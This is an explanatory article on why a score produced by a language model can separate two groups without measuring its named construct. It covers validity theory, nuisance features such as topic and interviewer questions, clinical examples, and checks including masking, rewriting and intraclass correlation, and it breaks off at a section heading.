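# When an LLM-derived score separates groups without measuring what it claims to measure

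## What group separation and construct validity mean

Researchers in psychology, political science and related fields increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to score text. The model receives a post, a speech or an interview transcript and returns a number for something nobody can observe directly, such as the author's anxiety, ideology or appetite for risk. An easy and long-established way to check such a score is to compare two groups that should differ on it. The score passes if, for example, posts by people with an anxiety diagnosis get higher anxiety scores than posts by people without one.

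A score that separates people with and without an anxiety diagnosis may not measure anxiety. The two groups may also differ in what they write about, how long they write and whom they address, and a score that reflects only those differences can separate them just as well. Such a score may be useless for telling which of two patients is more anxious. Psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for this problem in the 1950s, for questionnaires and ability tests, and it applies to language models with few changes.

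### How a language model produces a score

An LLM-derived measure is any number or label that a language model, or a procedure built on one, assigns to a text or its author. The simplest procedure is a prompted rating, in which the researcher writes an instruction ("Rate this author's willingness to take financial risks from 1 to 7. Answer only with a number"), adds the text and records the reply. The researcher must choose the wording, the model and the settings that control randomness, and decide what to do when the model refuses or answers with a paragraph. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that used prompting to measure a social concept, in 50 separate tasks. In 29 of these tasks, the researchers gave no definition of the concept beyond a word or short phrase. In one, the model had to answer 1 or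 0 to whether a post was offensive, with no definition of "offensive".

Embedding distance scores a post without asking the model a question. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The researcher computes embeddings for the post ($p$) and for two anchor sentences, such as "I am happy to gamble my savings" ($a$) and "I never put my savings at risk" ($b$). The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, $\cos(u,v)=u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. The score is $\cos(p,a)-\cos(p,b)$, which is how much closer the post is to the gambling sentence than to the cautious one.

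To build a trained classifier, the researcher collects labelled texts, adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, and applies it to new texts. The output is usually a probability, and what it measures depends mostly on where the labels came from. If human readers judged each text for risk tolerance, the classifier learns to imitate their judgements. If the labels only record which group each author belongs to, the classifier learns to tell the groups apart using any differences it can find, so the group difference it later shows is what it was trained to produce. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an old precedent, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The developers of this psychiatric questionnaire first established it by its power to tell groups of patients from "so-called normals", and other researchers then had to find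 out what kind of personality went with each pattern of scores.

### An invented example: two forums

Suppose a researcher collects posts from two online forums, one for day traders, who buy and sell within hours or days, and one for people saving for a pension. A language model scores each author's risk tolerance, meaning their willingness to risk larger losses for a chance of larger gains. With the authors' permission, the researcher also uses their account records to calculate the share of each account held in volatile assets such as single stocks, options and cryptocurrencies.

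That share is the behavioural channel, a record of what someone did that the researcher obtained independently of the scored text. The researcher can use it to check whether people with higher scores hold more volatile accounts among the day traders alone, and among the pension savers alone. Comparing the forums cannot show this. The within-group correlation is the correlation between score and behaviour among members of the same group.

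### Discriminative and discriminant validity

Risk tolerance is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct also comes with statements of the form "people who have this attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y", at least with some probability. Calling a score "risk tolerance" therefore implies a prediction about behaviour.

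Discriminative validity, also called known-groups validity, is evidence that a score differs between groups already known or believed to differ on the construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with a scale of attitudes toward the church. L. L. Thurstone and E. J. Chave validated the scale by showing that church members and people who did not attend church scored differently. They wanted to measure attitudes rather than attendance, but if the two groups had scored alike, the result would have "seriously challenged the test".

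Cronbach and Meehl also warn against a score that separates groups too completely. Some churchgoers are lukewarm and some absentees are devout, so the two groups' scores should overlap. Test builders choose items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect. In the extreme case for the two forums, a score of 1 for every author on the day-trading forum and 0 for everyone else would separate the forums perfectly but could not rank any two day traders.

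Discriminant validity is evidence that a score is not merely measuring some other construct. Despite the name, it does not refer to separating groups. In the example from *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), a depression scale should not turn out to be an anxiety scale. One way to check is to see whether it predicts outcomes tied to depression better than outcomes tied to anxiety. The classic failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence", which *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) re-examined using R. L. Thorndike's data. Three of its subtests (memory, comprehension and vocabulary, all with social content) correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, but each correlated .31 to .48 with the matching subtest of an ordinary test of mental alertness. These figures do not support treating social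 intelligence as a separate dimension.

A score can easily separate groups without having construct validity. A score that measured only interest in the stock market would probably separate day traders from pension savers very well, whatever trait it claimed to measure. Papers sometimes use one term for the other, so it is safer to ignore the label and check whether they compared the averages of two groups or examined the score's relation to a neighbouring construct.

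### Convergent and criterion evidence

Convergent evidence is agreement between a score and an independent measure of the same construct. In the forum case, that measure might be a risk tolerance questionnaire that the same authors filled in. Criterion evidence is a relation between the score and an outside outcome that the construct should predict, such as the share of an account in volatile assets. Psychologists call this predictive validity when the outcome comes later than the test and concurrent validity when the two come at about the same time.

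Researchers use different names for the most common check, which is to compare a model's labels with human labels. Desai and colleagues classify it as convergent validity. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a kind of criterion validity because the human labels serve as the established standard. "Convergent" seems the better word, since the human readers are themselves only estimating the construct. Desai and colleagues found agreement with some accepted measure, human or computational, in 39 of their 50 tasks. The papers reported no validation for 8 tasks and only one kind of evidence for 28 of the other 42.

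Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence of validity when the measures differ more. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar attempts to measure a trait, to validity, which is agreement between very different attempts. Running the same prompt twice tests reliability, the share of variation in a score that recurs on repetition, and giving the same post to a second language model is only a slightly different test. Human readers differ more from the model, but they see the same words, so if trading slang makes a timid author sound bold, it may bias both their ratings and the model's. Account records are more independent because they do not depend on the post's wording.

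Campbell and Fiske argued more broadly that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the scores. Separating their effects requires at least two traits and two methods. Suppose a language model scores anxiety and depression from diary entries, and a clinician rates both in an interview. The six correlations among these four measures form a small multitrait-multimethod matrix. The model's anxiety score should correlate well above zero with the clinician's anxiety rating. That correlation should also be higher than the one between the model's anxiety score and the clinician's depression rating, which share neither trait nor method. A harder requirement is that it exceed the correlation between the model's own anxiety and depression scores, which share only a method. With three or more traits, the correlations among the traits should also follow the same pattern under every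 method.

Most of the data Campbell and Fiske collected did not meet their criteria for validity. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their peers for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated .63 to .78, while peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated only .10 to .16. The children seem to have rated their general impression of each classmate rather than four separate traits. A language model that rates a post for several traits could do much the same, and a researcher who asks for only one trait would have no way to notice.

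### Three accounts of construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. This definition is close to the mainstream view, but not everyone accepts it. The three most influential accounts differ on how much a group difference can show.

Cronbach and Meehl tie the meaning of a construct to a "nomological network", the expected relations among constructs and things one can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness" and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores fall in the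 expected order across four diagnostic groups, with anxiety patients scoring highest. Correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which is evidence against ambition.

The original account treats group differences as real evidence, but only as one kind among several, and they can't rule out rival explanations. Day traders should outscore pension savers if the score measures risk tolerance, but also if it measures interest in markets or, quite possibly, youth. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to many successful predictions about dissimilar things than to a few about similar ones, so a second pair of investment forums would add less evidence than the account records would. They also doubt that a single coefficient can express construct validity, although data can sometimes set bounds on how much of a test's variance reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is by definition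 independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound, so the true share is somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. A difference between two group averages sets no such bounds on how closely the score follows the construct within a group.

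The second account comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, and Michael Kane, who refined it. They ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) Messick called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and *Validity of Psychological Assessment* extends the concept to the social consequences of using a score. The same score can therefore be well supported for one purpose and badly supported for another. The gap between the forums supports the claim that day traders' posts score higher on average. It modestly supports reading the score as risk tolerance, if other research already shows that day traders tolerate more risk. It gives almost no support for a broker using the score to decide which customers may trade options, because that use requires ranking individuals.

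One weakness of this approach is that it offers little help in working out what the construct is, as Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them. On this reading, the first two accounts complement each other more than they compete.

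*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects both. It holds that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Denny Borsboom argues the case at greater length in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but weighing people does not measure their height. Borsboom also considers psychology's networks too loose to identify any one attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many things qualify. Defining an attribute as whatever is higher among day traders than among pension savers is even less specific.

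On the causal account, neither a group difference nor any other correlation can make a score valid, though correlations may hint at a cause. The forum gap could have two explanations. Differences in risk tolerance may change how people write, and the writing may change the score. Or the forum's subject matter may change the writing, and so the score, with risk tolerance playing no part. The averages look the same in both cases, but the model measures risk tolerance only in the first.

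By the same reasoning, a score can be valid even if it shows no correlation within a group. Borsboom imagines an accurate ruler and a set of rods that are all exactly the same length. The correlation between reading and length in that set is zero, but the ruler is still valid. Likewise, if the members of the pension forum hardly differ in risk tolerance, a valid score could show no correlation with their accounts.

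Freiesleben, writing about tests of what LLMs can do, defends the network against this criticism. If the causal structure is real, it should produce the expected correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for validity. Freiesleben also thinks the causal account demands too much of tests on language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an inner attribute. This concern applies less to the forum authors, who are people and may well differ in how much risk they can tolerate.

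For a researcher whose score separates two groups, the most useful part of the causal account is Borsboom and colleagues' advice to study the processes through which the attribute affects the score. When a language model produces the score, the researcher can test the last step, from text to score, by changing the text of a post and seeing how the score changes.

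## Finding out what makes the groups' scores differ

### An older lesson from personality tests

Early personality questionnaires used questions that their writers judged relevant, and the scores often agreed poorly with outside evidence about the people who answered. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, the precedent that Cronbach and Meehl describe, instead selected its questions by comparing groups. Starke Hathaway, the psychologist who developed its basic clinical scales, started with a pool of 504 statements with no explicit rationale. A statement went onto a scale if patients with a given diagnosis answered it differently from other people. In 1945, ten years before his paper with Cronbach, Paul Meehl defended the method and warned against accepting questions just because their content seemed right.

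According to *Which Way is Up?*, the depression scale in the revised edition has 57 true-or-false statements. People score a point for each "true" answer to 20 of them, such as "I cry easily", and for each "false" answer to the other 37, such as "I am happy most of the time". *Which Way is Up?* calls choosing statements by group difference precarious. Two samples of people never differ in depression alone. If the patients were also older, statements about stiff joints might have ended up on the scale.

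The psychologist Irwin Berg took the idea furthest, proposing that people who deviate from the norm in one important way, for example by having schizophrenia, also tend to give unusual answers to questions of almost any kind. If so, the content of a test's questions hardly matters, a view reflected in the title of a 1959 chapter, "The Unimportance of Test Item Content". In 1949, Berg and two colleagues produced a test in which people said how much they liked or disliked abstract designs, and later work also used sounds.

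This suited Berg, who wanted to sort people into groups, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to name a score after a construct. If a taste for abstract designs can separate patients from other people, then separating them is not evidence that a test's content relates to their illness. A researcher who trains a classifier on group labels repeats Hathaway's procedure, with thousands of text features in place of 504 statements. A researcher who instead prompts an LLM for a rating cannot see which features of the text the rating depends on, even though the prompt names the construct.

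### Construct and nuisance features

A text reflects the construct, $C$, and also a set of nuisance features, $Z$. These are properties such as topic, length and style that can move the score without any change in the construct. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of the two plus random error, $S = aC + bZ + e$. The gap between two groups' average scores is then

$$\Delta S = a\,\Delta C + b\,\Delta Z,$$

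where $\Delta C$ and $\Delta Z$ are the differences between the groups' averages. If $a$ is zero, the score has nothing to do with the construct, but the groups still differ by $b\,\Delta Z$.

Suppose the day traders in the forum example use 3 trading terms per 100 words and the pension savers use 0.5. If each extra term per 100 words adds 0.8 points to a seven-point risk rating, the forums' ratings will differ by 2 points even if attitude to risk has no effect on them. Collecting more posts will only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

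Almost any two groups that differ on a construct will differ on some nuisance feature too. People choose a forum because of its subject, and patients talk to clinicians about their symptoms. Nuisance features may also come from text the author didn't write, such as the interviewer's questions in a transcript or the forum's name in a scraped post.

### Why an embedding does not isolate the construct

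In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers cannot simply read a construct off an embedding. Their proof adapts a 2019 result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues. If one construct $c$ (risk tolerance) and one nuisance feature $z$ (topic) are independent and standard normal, the points on a graph of $c$ against $z$ form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, $(c+z)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z-c)/\sqrt{2}$, which are also independent and standard normal.

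There are two possible accounts of how people produce posts. In one, a function $G$ turns $c$ and $z$ into a post. In the other, a different function takes the new coordinates, rotates them back and then applies $G$. Both accounts produce the same posts with the same probabilities. An unsupervised method learns only from the posts, without labels, so it cannot distinguish the two accounts. It may return a coordinate whose variance is half risk tolerance and half topic. The same holds for many nuisance features and any rotation $R$ with $R^\top R = I$.

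The proof assumes that the cloud is round (an "isotropic Gaussian prior") and that the method is unsupervised. If the cloud were lopsided, rotating it would change its shape and this proof would fail. The embedding may also still contain the construct. If human readers rate some posts for risk tolerance, a researcher can search the embedding for a direction that matches their ratings.

Prompted ratings differ because the process is not unsupervised. The prompt specifies the construct, and developers have trained the model on human examples and preferences. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether such a rating isolates risk tolerance, and the researcher has to test it. Li and colleagues argue that larger models don't solve the problem, but their argument is about embeddings, which preserve everything in a text, including the topic, more faithfully as they improve.

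Even an embedding that kept the construct and the nuisance features in separate compartments would not make cosine similarity safe. For two posts $i$ and $j$, Li and colleagues write the similarity as

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}.$$

Suppose the construct part of each embedding has length 1 and the topic part has length 3. Two posts about the same stock option, one eager and one horrified, have opposite construct parts and identical topic parts, so their similarity is $(-1+9)/10 = 0.8$. Two equally eager posts on unrelated topics have a similarity of only $(1+0)/10 = 0.1$.

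The risk score described earlier subtracts a post's similarity to one anchor sentence from its similarity to another, which removes some of the topic's effect. If the two anchors' embeddings have the same topic part and the same length, the topic terms cancel in the numerator. The topic still adds to the length of the post's embedding in the denominator, which pulls the scores of heavily topical posts towards zero. Real anchors also rarely match that well, because a word like "gamble" relates to casinos as well as to risk.

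### A score that topic mostly predicts

Li and colleagues use GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human readers labelled for emotions, as an example. Their score is the probability that a comment carries the label "gratitude", estimated from a sentence embedding. They try to predict the score from nuisance features alone. Length and style features, such as the number of exclamation marks, explain about 2 per cent of the score's variation. Topic features explain about 78 per cent, and adding length and style to them makes almost no difference.

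This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because the topic features come from weighted counts of the words in each comment and so probably include the word "thanks". The comments with the highest scores were "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks". People express gratitude by saying thank you, so it seems wrong to treat those words as a nuisance variable. Together, the topic, length and style features also predict the human labels with an AUC of 0.966. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grateful comment ranks above a randomly chosen one that isn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

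Adding the score to the nuisance features raises the AUC to 0.983 and halves the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent. The score therefore contains information about gratitude that the nuisance features lack, even though they predict most of it. The score also makes mistakes one would expect if it relied on particular words, such as a false positive on a sarcastic insult that began by thanking its target.

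The same difficulty will come up with the forums. "All in" and "leverage" are trading vocabulary, but risk-tolerant people also use them. Whether such words belong to $C$ or $Z$ depends on how the researcher defines risk tolerance, so no regression can determine it.

Papers that propose measures of this kind seldom test for this problem. Li and colleagues coded 17 influential papers published at leading language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025, each proposing a computational measure of a social construct such as ideology or hate. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisance features. Eleven offered partial evidence, such as balancing the topics in the data, and 6 offered none. Thirteen had no criterion evidence, which links a measure to relevant outcomes. The only paper that fully provided it measured how far teachers build on what their students say, and linked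 this to outcomes such as satisfaction with the teaching. Evidence of reliability was much stronger, with 11 papers reporting a proper statistic, usually for agreement among human annotators.

These counts are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues do not report that a second person coded the papers, and the line between "partial" and "no" depends on judgement. Several of the papers introduce collections of human-labelled text rather than embedding scores, so the sample is broader than the argument it supports.

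### Ratings that separate patients from controls but say little about individuals

*AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (Xu, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) shows how prompted ratings can separate groups while giving a clinician little information about any one person. The study used transcripts of people describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a standard drawing of a kitchen scene, with 277 descriptions from 191 patients and 182 from 96 controls. Four language models from 2024 rated each transcript from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on seven aspects of language and thought. The prompt included definitions and five worked examples.

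After correcting for age, gender and education, Xu and colleagues found that nearly all the ratings separated the two groups. The results for "causal and temporal relations", which is the ability to describe events in a logical order, are typical of how the models differed:

| Model | Mean, controls | Mean, patients | Group difference (Hedges' g) | ICC | Variation between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
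| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.06 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.79 | 2.25 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.02 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 1.68 | 2.04 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Hedges' g is the difference between the groups' mean scores divided by the typical spread within the groups (the table omits the minus sign). All four differences are statistically significant. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. For GPT-4o mini and LLaMA, the ICC on this scale is 0.02, so almost none of the variation comes from such differences. The group means still differ because averaging over hundreds of transcripts cancels most of the error in individual scores.

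Xu and colleagues calculated the ICC from two visits by people whose diagnosis had not changed, not from two runs of a model on the same transcript. A low value can therefore come from the model's inconsistency, from a person describing the picture differently on another day, or from a real change in health.

It can also come from a model that gives nearly everyone the same score. The last column of the table shows how much a person's score typically varied between visits, relative to its average. For GPT-4o mini this was only 8 per cent. Its scores were steady, but they clustered around 2 for both patients and controls, so there were few differences between people that could persist across visits. LLaMA has the same ICC, but apparently because its scores varied much more between visits, by 49 per cent.

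Claude did best overall, and its ratings correlated between −.39 and −.65 with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognition on which higher scores are better. But controls averaged 29.1 and patients 19.7. When both groups are pooled, a rating that reflected only group membership would also correlate with the test. Only a within-group correlation could rule out that explanation.

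Eight speech-language pathologists also reviewed Claude's assessments of ten transcripts and rated their agreement at 3.99 out of 5 on average. They could see each speaker's diagnosis and test score, which may have made them more willing to agree. Their complaints are more informative than this rating. Claude had treated informal forms such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment on four of the seven scales. It had also marked people down for not mentioning what the characters were thinking, although speakers are usually told to say what they see. Informal speech is clearly a nuisance feature. The patients in this collection averaged 12.3 years of education and the controls 13.9. The statistical correction would remove differences that follow years of schooling, but not differences in speech habits among people with the same schooling.

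Xu and colleagues could run only LLaMA on a second, private collection from Wisconsin, where the patients had much milder symptoms. On that collection, LLaMA's ratings of the manual transcripts did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the seven scales. The result of a known-groups test depends partly on how different the researcher chose the groups to be.

### When the data reveal the group

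Sometimes the way researchers chose or recorded the groups introduces a nuisance feature into the data, and the score can then separate the groups almost perfectly. Researchers studying mental health through social media needed many users with a known illness, but few had access to medical records, so they used public behaviour as a substitute for a diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) published an influential warning about this practice, *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They trained three classifiers for schizophrenia on such substitutes, then tested the classifiers on people whose diagnosis, or lack of one, clinicians had confirmed.

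Ernala and colleagues trained one classifier on 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's Twitter account, a second on 412 users who had written that they had been diagnosed with schizophrenia, and a third on 153 users whose statements of diagnosis psychiatrists had judged genuine. On further users of the same kind as those each was trained on, the classifiers had AUCs of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85 respectively. On the clinical group, their AUCs were 0.20, 0.38 and 0.51. A fourth classifier, trained on other patients from the clinical group, had an AUC of 0.82.

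The classifier that did best on its own data did worst on the patients, and its errors suggest why. It treated words such as "mental", "health" and "illness" as strong signs of schizophrenia, but the organisation's followers probably included carers, clinicians and campaigners, who use these words a lot. Ernala and colleagues had matched the comparison group on language, number of posts and number of followers, but they had also removed anyone who mentioned schizophrenia, which made the difference in topic between the groups larger by design. The classifier predicted schizophrenia for a healthy person who joked about being mentally ill. It missed patients who swore a lot, because swearing was more common among the controls in its training data.

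The exact figures are unreliable because the clinical test covered only 20 patients and 9 healthy people. With samples this small, chance alone could move an AUC of 0.5 by about 0.2 in either direction. The three classifiers were also trained on Twitter posts, while 99 per cent of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook. The change of platform may explain some of the drop from 0.95 to 0.20, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

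The concern persists in later work. *Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* (2023) examined public statements of a diagnosis and noted that nobody had validated such substitutes. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a systematic review, found that most studies had no clinical diagnoses, and that two studies that had them reported the most modest results. In the chapter *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, De Choudhury (2025), who co-wrote the 2019 study, attributes the failure to weak theory, biased samples and doubt about what the substitutes measured, and recommends using data from patients who agree to share both their posts and their clinical records.

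Interview transcripts have a different weakness, because the interviewer's questions can also separate the groups. In DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews, an animated character called "Ellie", controlled by a human operator, asks people about their lives and their mood. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained some classifiers only on the participants' answers and others only on Ellie's questions. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1. Their best classifier scored 0.85 with the answers and 0.88 with the questions.

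Most of the useful information was in the second half of the interview. Another classifier scored 0.84 with Ellie's questions from that half and only 0.60 with her questions from the first half. Ellie might ask anyone whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, so that question was little use to the classifier. But if the person said yes, she asked follow-up questions, such as how long ago the diagnosis was and whether they still went to therapy. Her questions therefore reflected what the participant had just disclosed, and a classifier could use them to pick out depressed people without using anything about how they speak.

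Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in two more sets of interviews. In one set, which was in Italian, the controls matched the patients on age, gender and education. A classifier that saw only the interviewer's words still scored 0.98, against 0.79 for one that saw only the participants' words. Matching could not remove this difference because it came from what the interviewers said. The advantage of using the interviewer's words was less consistent on held-out test interviews. In DAIC-WOZ, one type of classifier did slightly better with the interviewer's words (0.62 against 0.59), but another did much worse (0.53 against 0.68).

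In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) cut everything except the silences from recordings of people describing the Cookie Theft picture. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) A model identified Alzheimer's disease from these silences with 98.9 per cent accuracy. After the researchers reduced the background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent. The likeliest explanation is that patients and controls were recorded in different acoustic conditions.

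Xu and colleagues drew most of their dementia transcripts from the same collection, the Pitt corpus. Background noise cannot reach a language model through a transcript that a person typed. It might affect the ratings through an automatic transcript, if it causes more transcription errors for one group than for the other. Xu and colleagues tried both kinds of transcript, and the ratings mostly separated the groups less well with the automatic ones. That counts against a large effect of noise, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

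### Four checks, in order

The checks below are ordered from least to most laborious. A researcher studying the two forums could do all of them before asking anyone for account records.

**Regress the score on nuisance features.** Li and colleagues recommend listing the features in advance, in blocks such as topic, length and style, and reporting how well each block predicts the score in texts that played no part in fitting the regression. For a group comparison it makes sense to add group membership:

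$$S_i = \alpha + \tau\,G_i + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_{k,i} + \epsilon_i,$$

where $G_i$ is 1 for a day trader and 0 for a pension saver. The coefficient $\tau$ is the gap that remains between authors whose posts have the same length, topic and style. If the 2-point gap shrinks to 0.2, nuisance features can account for most of it. If there are human ratings or some other outside label for the construct, a further regression can show whether the score predicts the label better than the nuisance features do alone, as in the gratitude example.

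The regression can only adjust for features on the list, and nobody studying depression interviews had thought to list the interviewer's follow-up questions. It can also remove real differences in the construct when the "topic" words express that construct. Running the regression only on the two groups together can mislead too. Trading vocabulary will partly predict any score that separates the forums, even a perfect measure of risk tolerance, because both the vocabulary and the score differ between forums. Repeating the regression separately among the day traders and among the pension savers avoids this problem.

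**The researcher can match posts on topic and length** instead of adjusting for topic with a regression, for example by comparing posts of similar length from both forums about buying a house. Matching makes it obvious when the groups hardly overlap. If almost no pension savers write about options, a regression will still produce an adjusted gap by extrapolating, but a researcher who tries to match the posts about options will find few pairs.

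Matching balances only the features the researcher chose, as the Italian interviews show. Random assignment would also balance the features nobody thought of, but researchers can't assign people to be day traders. The matched posts may also be unusual. Day traders who write at length about mortgages may be the cautious ones, in which case matching could shrink the gap by removing real differences in risk tolerance.

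**Masking names and group cues.** The researcher replaces company names, usernames, forum names and stock symbols with neutral placeholders, deletes quoted text and interviewers' questions, and scores the posts again. If the gap between the groups shrinks a lot, the score depended on those cues. The researcher can also score the deleted material by itself, as in the studies of interviewers' questions and silent recordings. If a model rates authors' risk tolerance from only their forum names and usernames, and the ratings still separate the groups, they do so without measuring risk tolerance.

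Masking leaves slang, sentence length and tone in place, and a capable model may work out the forum from those. Placeholders can be cues too, since a post with six masked stock symbols obviously comes from a trader. With embeddings, researchers can also remove the directions that best predict a nuisance feature. But if risk tolerance and trading talk lie in similar directions, this will also remove some of the information about risk tolerance.

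**One test is to rewrite texts so that only $C$ or only $Z$ changes.** For example, the invented post "Put half my savings into call options this morning and slept fine" could become "Moved half my pension into a single mining fund this morning and slept fine." This changes the topic but not the attitude, so the score should stay about the same. Changing it to "Thought about putting savings into call options this morning and felt sick" changes the attitude but not the topic, so the score should fall. If switching the topic moves scores by 1.5 points on average and switching the attitude moves them by 0.3, the 2-point gap between the forums probably comes mostly from topic.

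Li and colleagues propose a related method, counterfactual neutralization, that makes rewriting part of the scoring. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct and leave everything else unchanged, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten version's score from the original's. They do not try the method in their gratitude example, so it is unclear how well it works in practice.

Rewriting comes closest to testing cause and effect, but it depends on each rewrite changing only the intended feature. A language model that makes a post more cautious may also make it longer, more polite and better spelled. Human readers who do not know the purpose of each rewrite should check a sample for such changes. If the same model writes and scores the new versions, the same error about how risk tolerance appears in writing may affect both steps, and the score will pass the test anyway. The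 method also tests only how the text affects the score, not whether people who tolerate more risk write bolder posts.

A shift of 0.3 points after a rewrite means little if the same model's score for the unaltered post can vary by half a point from one day to another.

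## Checking that the score is repeatable

Before comparing the forum authors' risk scores with their account records, a researcher should check how much the scores change when the posts stay the same. Random error in a score weakens its correlation with other measures. If noisy scores don't correlate with the account records, the researcher can't tell whether the model misjudges risk tolerance or just scores the same posts inconsistently.

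Repeatability cannot replace the comparison with behaviour. A program that counted trading terms would give each post the same score on every run, even if the count had nothing to do with risk tolerance.

Researchers use "reliable" to mean at least four things. The score may stay the same when the same model runs again, when the researcher rewords the prompt, when a different model does the scoring, or when human coders score the same texts. A score can do well on one check and badly on another, so a paper that reports "high reliability" should specify the check.

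### The intraclass correlation

Suppose a model scores five posts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in March. The provider then updates the model, and in June the same posts get 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Pearson's correlation between the two sets is 1, although every score rose by 2. *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* explains that Pearson's $r$ depends on how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, which need not be the line where the two scores are equal.

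The intraclass correlation can detect the change. It divides the variance of the scores into differences between texts ($\sigma_t^2$), differences in average level between repetitions ($\sigma_r^2$), and whatever is left over ($\sigma_e^2$). It has two main forms:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

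For the five posts, $\sigma_t^2$ is 2.5, $\sigma_r^2$ is 2 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 0. The consistency form is therefore 1, as is Pearson's $r$, but the agreement form is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating the different forms side by side, because a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign of systematic error.

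*A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores used ordinary correlations and no intraclass correlation. None of the studies that did use an intraclass correlation stated which version. It also matters whether the reliability figure is for a single run or the average of several, because averages are more reliable.

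A shift in level is harmless if the researcher scores every post in one batch, because adding 2 to every score changes neither the gap between the forums nor any correlation. But if the researcher scored the pension savers in March and the day traders in June, the update alone would put the forums 2 points further apart.

The choice of texts also affects the reliability estimate. Suppose that within each forum, lasting differences between authors and random error each have a variance of 0.25, so the intraclass correlation is 0.5. If the researcher pools two equally large forums whose averages are 2 points apart, the gap adds 1 to the variance between texts, and the correlation rises to 1.25/1.5, or 0.83. The scores are still no better at distinguishing authors within the same forum. Ranking those authors requires a reliability estimate calculated within that forum.

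### Running the same model again

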